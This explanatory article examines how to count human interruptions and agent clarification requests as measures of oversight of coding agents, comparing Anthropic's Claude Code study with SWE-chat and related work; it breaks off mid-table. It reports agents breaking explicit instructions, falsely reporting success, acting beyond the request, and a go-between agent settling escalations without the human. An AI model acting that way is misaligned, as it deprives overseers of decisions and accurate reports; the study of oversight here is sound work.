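# Human interruptions and agent clarification requests in AI agent sessions

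## The two ways an agent's work gets stopped

An AI agent is software that gives an AI model tools to take actions as well as write text. A coding agent, for example, can open and change a project's files and run commands on the developer's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools. Each use of a tool, such as opening a file or running the project's tests, is a tool call.

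Agents make many such calls in a row. When a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix some failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the result of each call informs the next step. A turn is the agent's work from one user message until it finishes, asks something or has to stop. A session is one continuous piece of work between a person and an agent, and it usually contains several turns. Anthropic's Claude Code glossary ends a turn only when Claude finishes responding, but its 2026 study used a wider definition, more useful for studying stops, in which a question or an interruption also ends a turn.

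An agent's work can stop partway because the person interrupts it, by halting or redirecting the agent, or because the agent requests clarification, by asking the person a question before it continues. Anthropic and a group at Stanford both published rates for the two in 2026, but these rates do not by themselves show how much control people keep over their agents. Nearly all the measurements come from coding, which was also the largest use of agents that Anthropic could see. Software engineering made up almost half of the tool calls that outside developers' systems made through Anthropic's public API.

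### One session, turn by turn

Suppose a developer who maintains a small shop's website tells an agent, "Add a page where customers can see their past orders." The agent reads through the project and finds two databases of orders, the live one and a copy that refreshes every night. Either would work, and she hasn't said which to use. The agent asks her, and she picks the copy.

That was a clarification request. It ended the first turn, and her answer starts the second. *Handle approvals and user input*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its agent software, gives a very similar example in which Claude may need to ask which database to use for a new project.

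In the second turn the agent writes some code and then needs to install a software package. The product's rules require her approval for installations, so a box appears and she clicks "yes". This is a permission prompt. The agent was not in doubt about anything, and whether the box appears depends on her approval settings, not on how certain the agent is. The documentation for Qoder, another coding agent, distinguishes approvals, where the user decides whether an operation may go ahead, from clarification questions, where the user supplies an answer. The two are easy to mix up because an application built on either product can receive both through the same function. Anthropic tells developers to distinguish them by checking which tool the agent called.

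A minute later she notices that the agent is editing the file for the checkout page, which has nothing to do with past orders. She presses Escape, which in Claude Code cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for instructions. This interruption ends the second turn. She could instead have typed "wrong file" and pressed Enter. The agent would then have read her message as soon as its current tool calls finished and changed course within the same turn. That would also count as an interruption, because she would be stepping in while the agent was working, even though the work would not stop.

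Real interruptions can be just as mundane. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions, gives the example of a user who asked for a change to a README, the file that introduces a project. The agent started running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and resent the request word for word.

In the shop example, the third turn begins when the developer names the right file. The agent finishes the page and reports that it works. She opens it on her phone and writes, "It's blank on mobile." Her message is pushback rather than an interruption because it is a complaint or correction that arrives after the turn has ended. Baumann and colleagues sort pushback into three types: corrections, where the user adds missing information or redirects the approach; rejections, where the user undoes or refuses the work; and failure reports like this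 one. Her message starts a fourth turn, in which the agent repairs the page.

In the third turn, the agent also set up the page so that anyone with an order number can open it without logging in, and the page shows names and home addresses. The agent did not ask about this and the developer did not notice, though she would have wanted to decide it herself. A turn like this is a missed stop, meaning that the work needed human input but neither the agent nor the human stopped it.

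The session had four turns, one interruption and one clarification request, so the interruption and clarification rates are both 25%. Three of the turns needed her input, over the database, the wrong file and the login. The work stopped in two of those three, which gives a catch rate of two thirds. Anyone with the log could quickly calculate the 25% figures, but the catch rate is much harder to calculate because someone has to judge whether a turn needed her input when nothing visibly went wrong.

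### Why it matters who starts the stop

An interruption requires someone who is watching and able to act. If the developer had gone to make coffee, the agent would have carried on with the checkout page. How much a late interruption helps depends on what the agent is doing. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo a bad edit even if she presses Escape late. According to Anthropic's guide, these copies do not cover actions on remote systems, such as databases and live deployments. If the agent had been deleting customer records from the live database, pressing Escape late might have helped very little.

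An agent can make a clarification request even when no one is watching, because it can stop, ask and wait for the developer to return. But the agent has to recognise that it needs input, and the product has to let it ask. In the third turn, the agent either did not see that the login was a decision for the developer, or saw it and went ahead. An observer could not tell which. Anthropic offers a setting for automated pipelines, "dontAsk", in which Claude Code refuses every action that would otherwise need approval and also blocks the tool for asking questions. The log of an agent under that setting will contain no questions from that tool, even if the agent had doubts.

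An interruption is evidence about the person's attention, while a clarification request is evidence about the agent's judgement, so they are poor substitutes for each other. Someone who stops watching because the agent asks good questions now depends on the agent she is supervising, rather than on her own attention, to know when she is needed. That may be sensible if the agent is good at recognizing when to ask.

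Neither an interruption nor a clarification request shows by itself that the right decisions reached a human. People interrupt for reasons unrelated to the quality of a decision. For example, Anthropic found that some users stop Claude Code because it is slow or because they already have what they need. Agents can also ask about trivial details while failing to ask about logins.

Agents' questions also do not always reach the user. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that rewrote six programs in another programming language. The agents escalated 125 matters nominally for the user, but a go-between agent resolved 96 of them and passed only 29 on to the human. Counting all 125 would overstate the human's part in the work by a factor of about four.

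Even when an agent asks a question, the person answering may not be overseeing its work carefully. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants worked with AI responses that contained errors. They later reported noticing the error in 40% of cases when the AI had asked clarifying questions, and in 50% when it had not. This is only one experiment, and its participants were not supervising coding agents, but it shows that more questions do not necessarily lead to more scrutiny.

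In *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, Anthropic emphasizes human approval for high-stakes decisions. Its example is an agent that handles a company's expenses and discovers that the company spends too much on software subscriptions. The company would probably want a human to approve before the agent starts cancelling them, but nobody needs to approve the adding-up that led to the discovery. A high clarification rate therefore doesn't show that an agent asks about the right decisions, because an agent could ask twenty questions about the adding-up and then cancel the subscriptions without approval.

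### How people supervise agents

The most direct method is to approve each action before it happens. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In this mode, the developer could have refused the edit to the checkout file beforehand, and the log would have shown a refused permission prompt rather than an interruption. A person can therefore control an agent closely while rarely interrupting it, which Anthropic gives as one reason new users of Claude Code interrupt it less than experienced users do.

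Another method is to let the agent run, watch what it does and step in when something looks wrong. The person turns on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without her approving each action. Interruptions are a natural sign that someone is supervising this way. Their absence is hard to interpret because the log looks the same whether she watched and saw nothing wrong or wasn't watching.

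The remaining method is to review the work afterwards. Claude Code has a mode that accepts file edits automatically, which Anthropic recommends to people who would rather review the changes in their editor. The person then exercises control through pushback in the session, or by making corrections by hand that never enter it. The interruption and clarification rates could both be zero even if the person reads every line. Reviewing afterwards works well when a person can undo the work, as with much programming, but poorly when an agent sends emails to customers.

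People mix these methods, and Claude Code users can switch modes in the middle of a session. The default mode matters because many people will never change it. In February 2026, Anthropic described manual approval of each action as Claude Code's default. By November, its documentation listed auto mode as the usual default for sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. For most actions in auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides for the user whether the action may run. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

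*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its makers designed it to operate without user involvement. It names five levels of autonomy, each after the user's role at that level.

| Level | The user's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and leaves the long-term planning to the user | Direct the whole workflow |
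| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works over long stretches, and consults the user on preferences and expertise | Pause the agent, comment and request changes, perhaps without any way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Supply passwords, accept or reject what the agent proposes |
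| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around blockers | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

The fourth label, "approver," may mislead. An approver in this scheme signs off on consequential actions and otherwise leaves the agent alone. Someone who approves every action has a much less autonomous agent, since Feng and colleagues class even a capable agent as low in autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. They also worry that approvers with little else to do may start to click "yes" without reading, and they leave open how designers could prevent this.

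Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. A developer can use the same model and tools to build an agent at any of the five levels. A level 3 agent routinely consults its user, while a level 5 agent can't take answers, and its user can redirect it only by shutting it off. If a company moves its product from level 3 towards level 5, the rates of agent questions and user redirections will both fall, even if the model is just as capable and its users just as attentive. The scheme also allows the "user" to be another AI agent, so a low level of autonomy guarantees that a user is involved, but not that the user is human.

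### What a change in the rates could mean

Over a year, an agent's users might come to interrupt it half as often while the agent asks twice as many questions. The agent may have learned to recognize when it needs help, so users no longer have to step in. Or users may have stopped watching, and the agent's questions cover only some of the problems they used to catch.

If both rates fall, the agent may be making fewer mistakes and meeting fewer real doubts. The rates could also fall because its makers have discouraged it from asking and its users aren't watching. In the shop session, there would have been no interruptions if the agent had gone straight to the right file, or if the developer had left her desk.

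Whether human control has weakened in any of these cases depends on how many of the decisions that needed a person still reached one, and on whether that person could do anything about them.

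## Deciding what to count as an interruption or a question

A session log holds key presses, tool calls and messages. Someone has to decide which of these are interruptions and which are clarification requests, and reasonable people can decide differently. Their choices can reverse the answer to a simple question, whether the agent or the person stops the work more often. Counting goes best in this order:

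1. Find where each turn begins and ends.
2. Mark who ended or paused it: the person, the agent or the product's rules.
3. Label the reason.
4. Choose what to divide by, such as turns, sessions or hours.
5. Check a sample of the labels by hand.

### Finding the turns

A new message from the user normally starts a turn, so the easiest method is to search the log for user messages, but software writes some of them. Claude Code can send an organisation telemetry about how its developers use the product. Anthropic's documentation notes that the record for a submitted prompt also appears on turns that Claude Code starts on its own. Transcripts also contain automated messages. Baumann and colleagues had to remove automatic interruption notes and messages inserted by the system before sorting prompts by topic. Automated messages add turns that no person began, which dilutes the rates of both interruptions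 and questions. A careless labeller could also mistake an automatic "tests failed" message for pushback from the user.

The same search can miss messages that people did send. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, analysed about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It classes the agent's step after a mid-run message as started by a tool, because the message reaches the model together with a tool result. To count mid-run messages, an analyst has to look inside turns as well as at the start of them.

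Questions can also occur within a turn. When Claude Code uses AskUserQuestion, its tool for asking the user questions, the answer can come back as a tool result and the agent carries on. Baumann and colleagues end a turn only at the agent's response, whereas Anthropic's 2026 study ended it at the question. Suppose an agent asks two questions during one request and then finishes the work. If questions end turns, the request counts as three turns, and two of them (67%) contain a question. If they don't, it counts as one turn and the rate is 100%. An analyst who keeps questions within turns but checks only the last event of each turn would miss both questions.

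Subagents further complicate the count. A subagent is a separate agent that the main agent starts to handle part of a job, and Baumann and colleagues found at least one in 48% of Claude Code sessions. If the main agent starts five subagents and the analyst counts each one's instructions as a new prompt, one request becomes six turns, and a single interruption gives a rate of 17% instead of 100%. Anthropic's traces, a more detailed form of telemetry, avoid this by placing a subagent's activity under the tool call that started it. A count of human involvement should group activity the same way and include a subagent's question only if it reached the user.

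### What the person does

A stop-key press is the clearest case of an interruption and usually leaves a marker in the log, but the marker may not show what the person was stopping. Baumann and colleagues found that ExitPlanMode, a tool Claude Code uses when it has finished a plan and is ready to start work, was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns but made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Some of those interruptions were probably people turning down a plan, so an analyst who counts plans as agent stops could count the same event twice, as a human interruption and as an agent stop.

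A denied permission prompt also prevents an action, and the person has to look at the action before refusing it, which is a good reason to count denials as human control. Denials differ from interruptions because the product has already paused the agent for a decision, so the person does not have to notice anything on her own.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's telemetry records each permission decision and which of six sources it came from. An analyst should count only the rejections that came from the user, because the configuration or a hook (a script that runs automatically) can also reject a call. The records of tool results can't be used to count rejections, because a rejected call never runs and so leaves no result.

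Messages typed while the agent runs are harder to classify. The sensible rule is to count a message as an interruption if it corrects or changes the work in progress. "Wrong file" counts because it redirects the work, but "When you're done, update the README too" doesn't, because it only adds a task for later. Excluding all mid-run messages would miss people who steer their agents by typing, while including all of them would count some people as intervening when they were only planning ahead.

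The case for counting pushback is that the agent's speed can determine whether a developer interrupts or complains afterwards. If an agent edits the wrong file in 20 seconds, the developer may not have time to stop it, so she complains afterwards. She might have interrupted if the same mistake had happened during a ten-minute turn. A faster agent could therefore lead to fewer interruptions and more pushback, even if she checks the work just as closely.

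Pushback needs its own rate because it can't stop an action that has already happened, and it is so common that it would dominate a combined rate.

### What the agent does

Structured questions are the easiest agent stops to count, because each one is logged as a call to a named tool. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, Claude Code called AskUserQuestion 784 times across 2,676 sessions, and Codex called request_user_input 53 times across 1,589. An agent can also write its question in an ordinary reply, so the lower Codex count doesn't mean that Codex rarely asks for help.

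An agent might end a reply with, "Should the page include cancelled orders?" If it has left the page unfinished while it waits, the question is a clarification request even though it isn't formatted as one. But agents also end replies with offers, such as "Would you like me to add tests?", after finishing what the user asked for. A useful test is whether part of the original request would remain undone if the user never answered. If so, the question counts as a clarification request.

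Finding questions in the closing text of an agent's reply requires that text, which an organisation may not have. By default, Anthropic's telemetry for Claude Code records the length of each response and user prompt but redacts the words. An organisation that never changed those settings can count calls to the question tool, but it can't find questions in closing text or tell a user's pushback from a new request.

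A plan offered for approval lets the person redirect the agent before it changes anything, which is a good reason to include it. But the user may have chosen a mode that requires the agent to present a plan. The agent then stops because of the product's rules, whether or not it had any doubts. Anthropic raises this problem about its own figures, which Claude Code's Plan Mode may have affected. The data from Baumann and colleagues contain 8,601 calls to AskUserQuestion and 2,966 to ExitPlanMode, so adding the plans would raise a count based on the question tool by about a third.

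Requests for credentials, such as a password or an access token, accounted for 12% of the reasons Claude Code stopped itself in Anthropic's study. These requests should count as agent stops because the agent handed the matter to a person, perhaps instead of looking for a way around the access restriction. They should have a separate label for agents that cannot proceed, because the request may not reflect any uncertainty about what to do next, and the person who pastes in a password may not review any of the work.

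### One log, four answers

Consider an invented log of 100 turns in which no turn contains more than one of these events:

| Event | Number |
|---|---|
| Structured questions | 3 |
| Questions in closing text | 9 |
| Plans offered for approval | 4 |
| Stop-key presses | 5 |
| Denied permission prompts | 2 |
| Messages typed while the agent runs | 6 |
| Pushbacks | 40 |

An analyst who wants only events with an obvious marker might compare structured questions with stop-key presses. Widening the definitions changes the result:

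| Agent stops include | Human stops include | Agent to human |
|---|---|---|
| Structured questions | Stop-key presses | 3:5 |
| Structured and closing-text questions | Stop-key presses | 12:5 |
| Both kinds of question, and plans | Stop-key presses, denials and mid-run messages | 16:13 |
| Both kinds of question, and plans | Stop-key presses, denials, mid-run messages and pushbacks | 16:53 |

The ratio of agent stops to human stops depends on what is counted, even though the behavior in the log is the same. At 3:5, the person seems to stop the work more often than the agent does. At 12:5, the agent stops more than twice as often as the person stops it. The two are nearly even at 16:13, and then counting pushback puts the person ahead by more than three to one.

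An analyst could count both kinds of question as clarification requests, count stop-key presses and mid-run redirections as interruptions, and report plans, denials and pushbacks separately. If all six mid-run messages were redirections, the result is 12 to 11, which is much too close to rank the two sides from 100 turns. This comparison best fits the ordinary meaning of the two terms, but readers should still be able to see all seven counts and add them up differently.

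The definition also has to stay the same from year to year. If last year's figure covers only structured questions and this year's also includes closing text, the agent's rate in this log would appear to quadruple, from 3% to 12%. Analysts should choose their rules before they see which ones produce the trend they prefer.

### Why permission prompts stay separate

Suppose the same log also contains 32 permission prompts, and the developer approved 30 and denied the two in the table. Adding the approved prompts to the agent's 16 stops would bring the total to 46. If she then turned on auto-approve, the prompts would disappear and the total would return to 16, even though the agent would be no more certain than before and she might be watching just as carefully.

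Denial counts have the same weakness, because a person can deny only the prompts she sees. Denials make more sense as a share of prompts, here 2 of 32, or about 6%. That share won't fall simply because the product displays fewer prompts, but a fall could mean either that the agent proposes better actions or that the person has started to approve without reading.

Telemetry can help distinguish human approvals from automatic ones. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, a guide for its Cowork agent, describes records that show whether the user approved an action, the user rejected it, or it went ahead under existing permissions. In Claude Code, a separate Anthropic product, a classifier makes many of these decisions in auto mode, so an "accept" in a log does not by itself show that a person approved the action.

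A request for approval can still be a clarification request if the agent chose to make it, for example by writing "This will delete the old table. Shall I go ahead?" when no rule required it to ask. Requests for approval or confirmation made up about 11% of the reasons Claude Code stopped itself in Anthropic's study. In a log, these requests can look very similar to permission prompts, so the analyst has to check whether the text came from the model or from the product.

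### Labelling the reason

Knowing who stopped the work doesn't explain why. Anthropic found that 32% of the reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% were that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Researchers studying oversight will care mostly about the corrections, but the complaints about waiting will be useful to people trying to make the product faster.

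A key press doesn't show why the user interrupted, so the analyst usually has to infer the reason from what happens afterward. If the user's next message is "use the copy, not the live database", she was making a correction. If she runs the tests herself and never comes back, she may have had enough help, lost patience or left for an unrelated reason. The labels have to include "unknown", or the labeller will invent reasons. Anthropic allowed for this by giving its classifier options such as "not inferable".

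Questions also need to be classified by why the agent asked them. An agent may ask for a decision, such as which of two databases to use, or for information, such as the result of a test it asks the user to run. The share of questions that ask for decisions is more relevant to control than the total number of questions.

### Turns, sessions or hours

Suppose a developer's agent takes on longer jobs between March and September, and she starts opening a new session for each task.

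| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 100 | 100 |
| Sessions | 25 | 50 |
| Average length of a turn | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Total agent work | 5 hours | 15 hours |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 |
| Interruptions per turn | 5% | 9% |
| Interruptions per session | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Interruptions per hour of agent work | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The rate per turn nearly doubles, the rate per session barely moves and the hourly rate falls by 40%, and all three are correct. The rate per turn measures how often one of her requests needs an interruption. But a nine-minute turn gives her three times as long to interrupt as a three-minute turn. If she had kept interrupting once an hour, September would have had 15 interruptions, not nine. So the rise per turn isn't evidence that she watches more closely. The hourly rate may have fallen because the agent made fewer mistakes in each hour, rather than because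 she watches less.

When turn length is changing, a report should give rates per turn and per hour. Comparing turns of similar length is better still. The report should also state whether the rate per turn counts events or turns with at least one event, since a person can send three corrections during a single turn.

Sessions are the least reliable denominator because their boundaries depend on users' habits. In Claude Code, clearing the conversation gives the session a new identifier, but resuming an old session can keep the existing one. Anthropic's session counter also goes up when someone resumes a session or opens a dashboard that isn't a conversation. Zhu and colleagues found an average of 9.2 requests per session but a median of one, so a few very long sessions can dominate an average. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* still groups turns into sessions to study supervision, because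 productivity measures correspond better to sessions.

Hourly rates should be based on the time the agent spends working, because elapsed time mostly reflects how long people leave sessions open. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the average session lasted 8.2 hours, but 7.6 of those hours were spent waiting for the human. The model generated text for about 16 minutes, and tools ran for about 24. One interruption per average session would come to 0.12 per hour of elapsed time and 1.5 per hour of agent work.

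Even tool time includes some waiting, because a call to the question tool can last until the person answers. Anthropic's traces record the wait for a permission decision separately, so it can be subtracted. When subagents run in parallel, their total work time can exceed the elapsed time. If five of them work side by side for ten minutes, they do 50 minutes of work, but ten minutes is the better figure for an interruption rate because the person had only that long to step in.

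### Missing sessions and wrong labels

Baumann and colleagues collected session logs that developers committed to public projects, and they warn that this collection may omit sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely. Those sessions probably contain more interruptions than usual. When the researchers inspected the 50 least successful sessions in their collection, they found that one of the most common problems was a user interruption that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful.

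A few missing sessions can change the interruption rate noticeably. Suppose a log contains 1,000 turns and 50 interruptions, a rate of 5%. If another 100 turns from abandoned sessions are missing, and 30 of them had interruptions, the true rate is 80 out of 1,100, or 7.3%. An analyst who can't recover the missing sessions can at least recalculate the rate under several assumptions about them and report how much it changes.

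Labelling errors can also distort the figures. Large logs have too many turns to read by hand, so researchers often use a language model to label them. Suppose 100 of 2,000 turns contain a real clarification request. The model correctly flags 90 of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,900 turns, or 95 turns. The measured rate is therefore 185 out of 2,000, or 9.25%, almost double the true rate of 5%, even though nearly 95% of the labels are correct. When an event is rare, a small error rate among the many turns without it can produce more false cases than there are real ones.

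Classification errors can also be mostly of one kind. When Anthropic checked how well Claude detected human involvement in its public API data, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Human text was often present even when nobody was steering the agent, such as when the agent was moderating a user's message. Anthropic therefore treated its estimates of human involvement as upper limits.

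Researchers can check a model's labels by having people label some of the same turns. *Programming by Chat* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 74,998 developer messages by intent and compared the model's labels with human labels for 400 of them. The model's macro-F1 score was 0.802. Macro-F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is the average of the scores for each category, which are lowered by both missed and false labels. This average can hide poor results on a rare category, so a study of clarification requests needs the error rates for that label.

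With those error rates, the analyst can correct the total. In the invented example, the model finds 90% of real questions and wrongly flags 5% of other turns. The estimated true rate is the reported rate minus the false-flag rate, divided by the difference between the two error-check figures:

(9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 5%

The correction works only if the hand-labelled sample contains enough of both kinds of turn. A random sample of 400 turns would include about 20 real questions, too few to estimate the 90% with much confidence. Labelling extra turns that the model flagged helps measure false alarms but not missed questions, so the sample must also include turns that the model didn't flag. The analyst then has to weight the two groups by their sizes in the full dataset.

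Analysts also need to repeat the checks when the product changes. Anthropic warns that any Claude Code release can change the transcript format and break tools that depend on it. If a rate jumps in the week of an update, analysts should not conclude that the agent or its users have changed until they have read some turns from before and after the update.

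## What the published rates show and why they disagree

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code asks questions more often than people interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse for Claude Code in SWE-chat. Their interruption rates are fairly close, but Claude Code asked questions in about 16% of turns on the hardest tasks in Anthropic's data, compared with 3% of all turns in SWE-chat. The two groups reported on different tasks, and they probably counted different things as questions.

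### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic runs Claude Code, so it can follow a session from start to finish, which it can't do for agents that other companies build on its public API. For privacy reasons, Claude labelled the sessions, and Anthropic's researchers worked with the totals instead of reading the sessions. The comparison of questions with interruptions uses 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, grouped by how complex the user's goal was.

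Interruptions and clarification requests both became more common as tasks got harder, but clarification requests rose faster. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic plotted the rates in a chart but did not give the values in its text. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post from a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%. These numbers are secondhand and should be cited that way. They fit Anthropic's other results, since 7.1% lies between the interruption rates it found for new and for experienced users.

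The 16.4% figure covers only the hardest tasks. If it is more than twice the rate on the simplest tasks, the rate on those is below 8.2%, and the average across all tasks lies somewhere between the two. Anthropic's post doesn't give that average, but citing 16.4% as the overall rate would overstate how often Claude Code asks for clarification.

Anthropic interprets the fact that Claude asks more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. A simpler explanation could be that harder tasks usually involve more decisions. An agent that asked about a fixed share of its decisions, chosen at random, would still ask more often on harder tasks.

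Anthropic also compared users by experience, looking only at people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Those with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Use of full auto-approve also rose with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by the 750th session. Anthropic's main explanation is that people stop approving each action and start watching instead. It adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer newcomers towards approvals.

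Another possibility is that the curves partly compare different people. A user who signed up in late September would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study came out in February. People who use an agent that heavily may have interrupted it often from their first week. To show that individuals change their habits, Anthropic would need to follow the same users from their early sessions to their later ones and leave out those who quit.

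Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled. This drop doesn't contradict the rise from 5% to 9%, because the staff averages are per session and show change over time, whereas the 5% and 9% are per-turn rates for users with different levels of experience.

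The 39% fall in interventions per session is hard to interpret without knowing how long the sessions were. If sessions shrank from 54 turns to 33, interventions per session would fall by 39% even if people kept intervening in 10% of turns. The doubled success rate applies only to the hardest tasks, and Claude judged both the difficulty and the success. Easier work is a less likely explanation for the fall. In a separate study of its engineers, Anthropic reported that code design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of their Claude usage and new features from 14% to 37%. If that shift continued through the autumn, it should have increased interventions.

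To find out why the work stopped, Anthropic had Claude examine 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group similar reasons together. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude had stalled, was taking too long or was doing too much | 17% |
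| To clear up a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next part, such as testing, themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements partway through | 5% |

About a third of the interruptions supplied context or a correction. Nearly as many, 31%, came from people who were tired of waiting, had what they needed or wanted to carry on by themselves. If the first share holds for experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, they give Claude context or a correction mid-turn in about three turns out of 100. Vague requests account for 13% of Claude's own stops. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice, which could reflect real doubt about which approach the user wants or a habit of presenting options.

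Anthropic acknowledges that it studied a single product, used overwhelmingly for software, and its results may not hold elsewhere. It could not check Claude's labels against the private sessions by hand, although it validated them on internal data where possible. The user base was changing quickly, doubling between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic also sells the product it studied, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis.

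### SWE-chat's public sessions

Anyone can examine the sessions that Baumann and colleagues used. Developers install a logging tool from the company Entire that records their sessions with coding agents and stores the transcripts next to their code. The researchers collect the transcripts that developers have made public on GitHub. Their first release, in April 2026, covered 205 projects. The second, in September, covers 707 projects and contains more than 229,000 user prompts from 589 people.

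About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and the researchers used only those when comparing their results with Anthropic's. They split the sessions by who wrote the code the developer finally saved: the human alone, both together, or the agent almost entirely, which they call vibe coding. Across the groups, Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Pushback followed about 46% of prompts in every group. Adding interruptions brings the total to 50.2%.

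These rates stayed fairly stable on average from January to September, even though vibe coding, in which people leave all the writing to an agent, grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. That growth could have led people to object less, or agents to ask more because they were making more of the decisions.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance, which leaves users to make up for it. The 3% question rate is weak evidence for this on its own. Many prompts give an agent nothing to ask about, and 12.6% of the prompts in SWE-chat concern routine version control, such as saving or merging changes. The high rate of pushback is better evidence, but it depends on how well a language model recognizes pushback.

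Two people first labelled the same 90 prompts and agreed in 85 cases on whether the prompt was pushback. The researchers then tested several models against 100 prompts with settled human labels. They chose a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, which got 79% right when separating pushback from other messages and 67% when also naming the type. GPT-5.4 got 83% and 74% but cost too much to run on whole transcripts. If all of Qwen's errors ran in one direction, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The errors probably cancel out in part, but the rate still shouldn't be stated more precisely than "about half". Interruption counts don't have this problem because the logs record interruptions directly.

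In an appendix, SWE-chat reports a second set of question rates that seems to conflict with the first. Agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns that involved writing code and 2.7% of turns that involved reviewing it. It's not obvious how these rates could average to about 3%, and the paper doesn't explain it.

The rates most likely disagree because the appendix leaves out more than half of the prompts. "Writing" covers requests to create, restructure or connect code, while "reviewing" covers requests to explain or test it. Debugging, version control and a large "other" category make up the remaining 56% of prompts. For the overall rate to be between 3.0% and 3.2%, agents would have to ask for clarification in roughly 1.4% to 2.7% of those turns. That is plausible, since an instruction like "commit this" rarely needs a follow-up question.

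This is still a guess, though. The shares of each kind of prompt cover every agent in the collection, but the 3% covers only Claude Code. The appendix also gives average turn lengths of 6.3 minutes for writing and 3.5 minutes for reviewing, which are hard to reconcile with 90% of Claude Code turns ending within a minute and a half. The appendix may have used a different set of turns. Until the researchers clarify this, 3% is the better figure for Claude Code overall, and the appendix is useful mainly for showing that questions are more than twice as common when the agent is writing code.

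### How much of the pushback is about the agent's mistakes

A user can push back because the agent got something wrong or because they changed their mind. Baumann and colleagues count both, since their category of corrections includes new requirements added mid-task. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower category, misalignment, defined as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer objects.

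The study covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Some developers used an agent inside a code editor and others used one from the command line. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible breakdowns, and a second pass removed those the transcript didn't support. That left 16,118 breakdowns, a little over half of the original list. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

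Tang and colleagues found 13 breakdown episodes per 100 user turns in editors and about 5 on the command line. SWE-chat also consists of command-line sessions, but its pushback rate of 46% is around nine times as high. This is partly because Tang and colleagues counted one episode per breakdown, even if the developer complained about it four times, and preferred to leave out doubtful cases. The comparison still suggests that the 46% does not measure the share of turns in which the agent made a mistake.

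The most quoted result will probably be that 91% of the breakdowns with a visible resolution needed explicit pushback from the developer, while agents corrected only 3% by themselves. This is weak evidence that agents don't catch their own errors, because the method makes the result almost inevitable. An episode enters the data only if the developer objected to something, so an error that the agent repairs before anyone complains is normally not counted. The 91% is also a share of a small subset, the 9% of episodes with a resolution that the researchers could see in the transcript.

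In 27% of the breakdown episodes, the agent misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those the developer had left out something important. A clarifying question would most plausibly have helped in this last group, which makes up about 12% of all episodes. For example, one agent took a request for pagination to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages to click through.

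However, more questions would not have satisfied every user, because some had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. Those cases fall in the largest category, agents breaking an explicit instruction, which makes up 38% of episodes.

Tang and colleagues also found that breakdowns per turn declined between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken instructions and false reports of success made up a growing share of the remainder. They caution that models and the mix of tools changed over the same months, so the decline alone doesn't show that any particular agent improved.

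Their study can't settle the disagreement between Anthropic and SWE-chat because it didn't measure interruptions or questions, and 5,785 of its sessions, about 69% of its command-line data, come from SWE-chat. It quotes rates from SWE-chat's first release, in which users interrupted in 5% of turns and pushed back in 41%. As SWE-chat more than tripled in size, the interruption rate barely changed and pushback rose by about five percentage points.

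### Why the question rates differ

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
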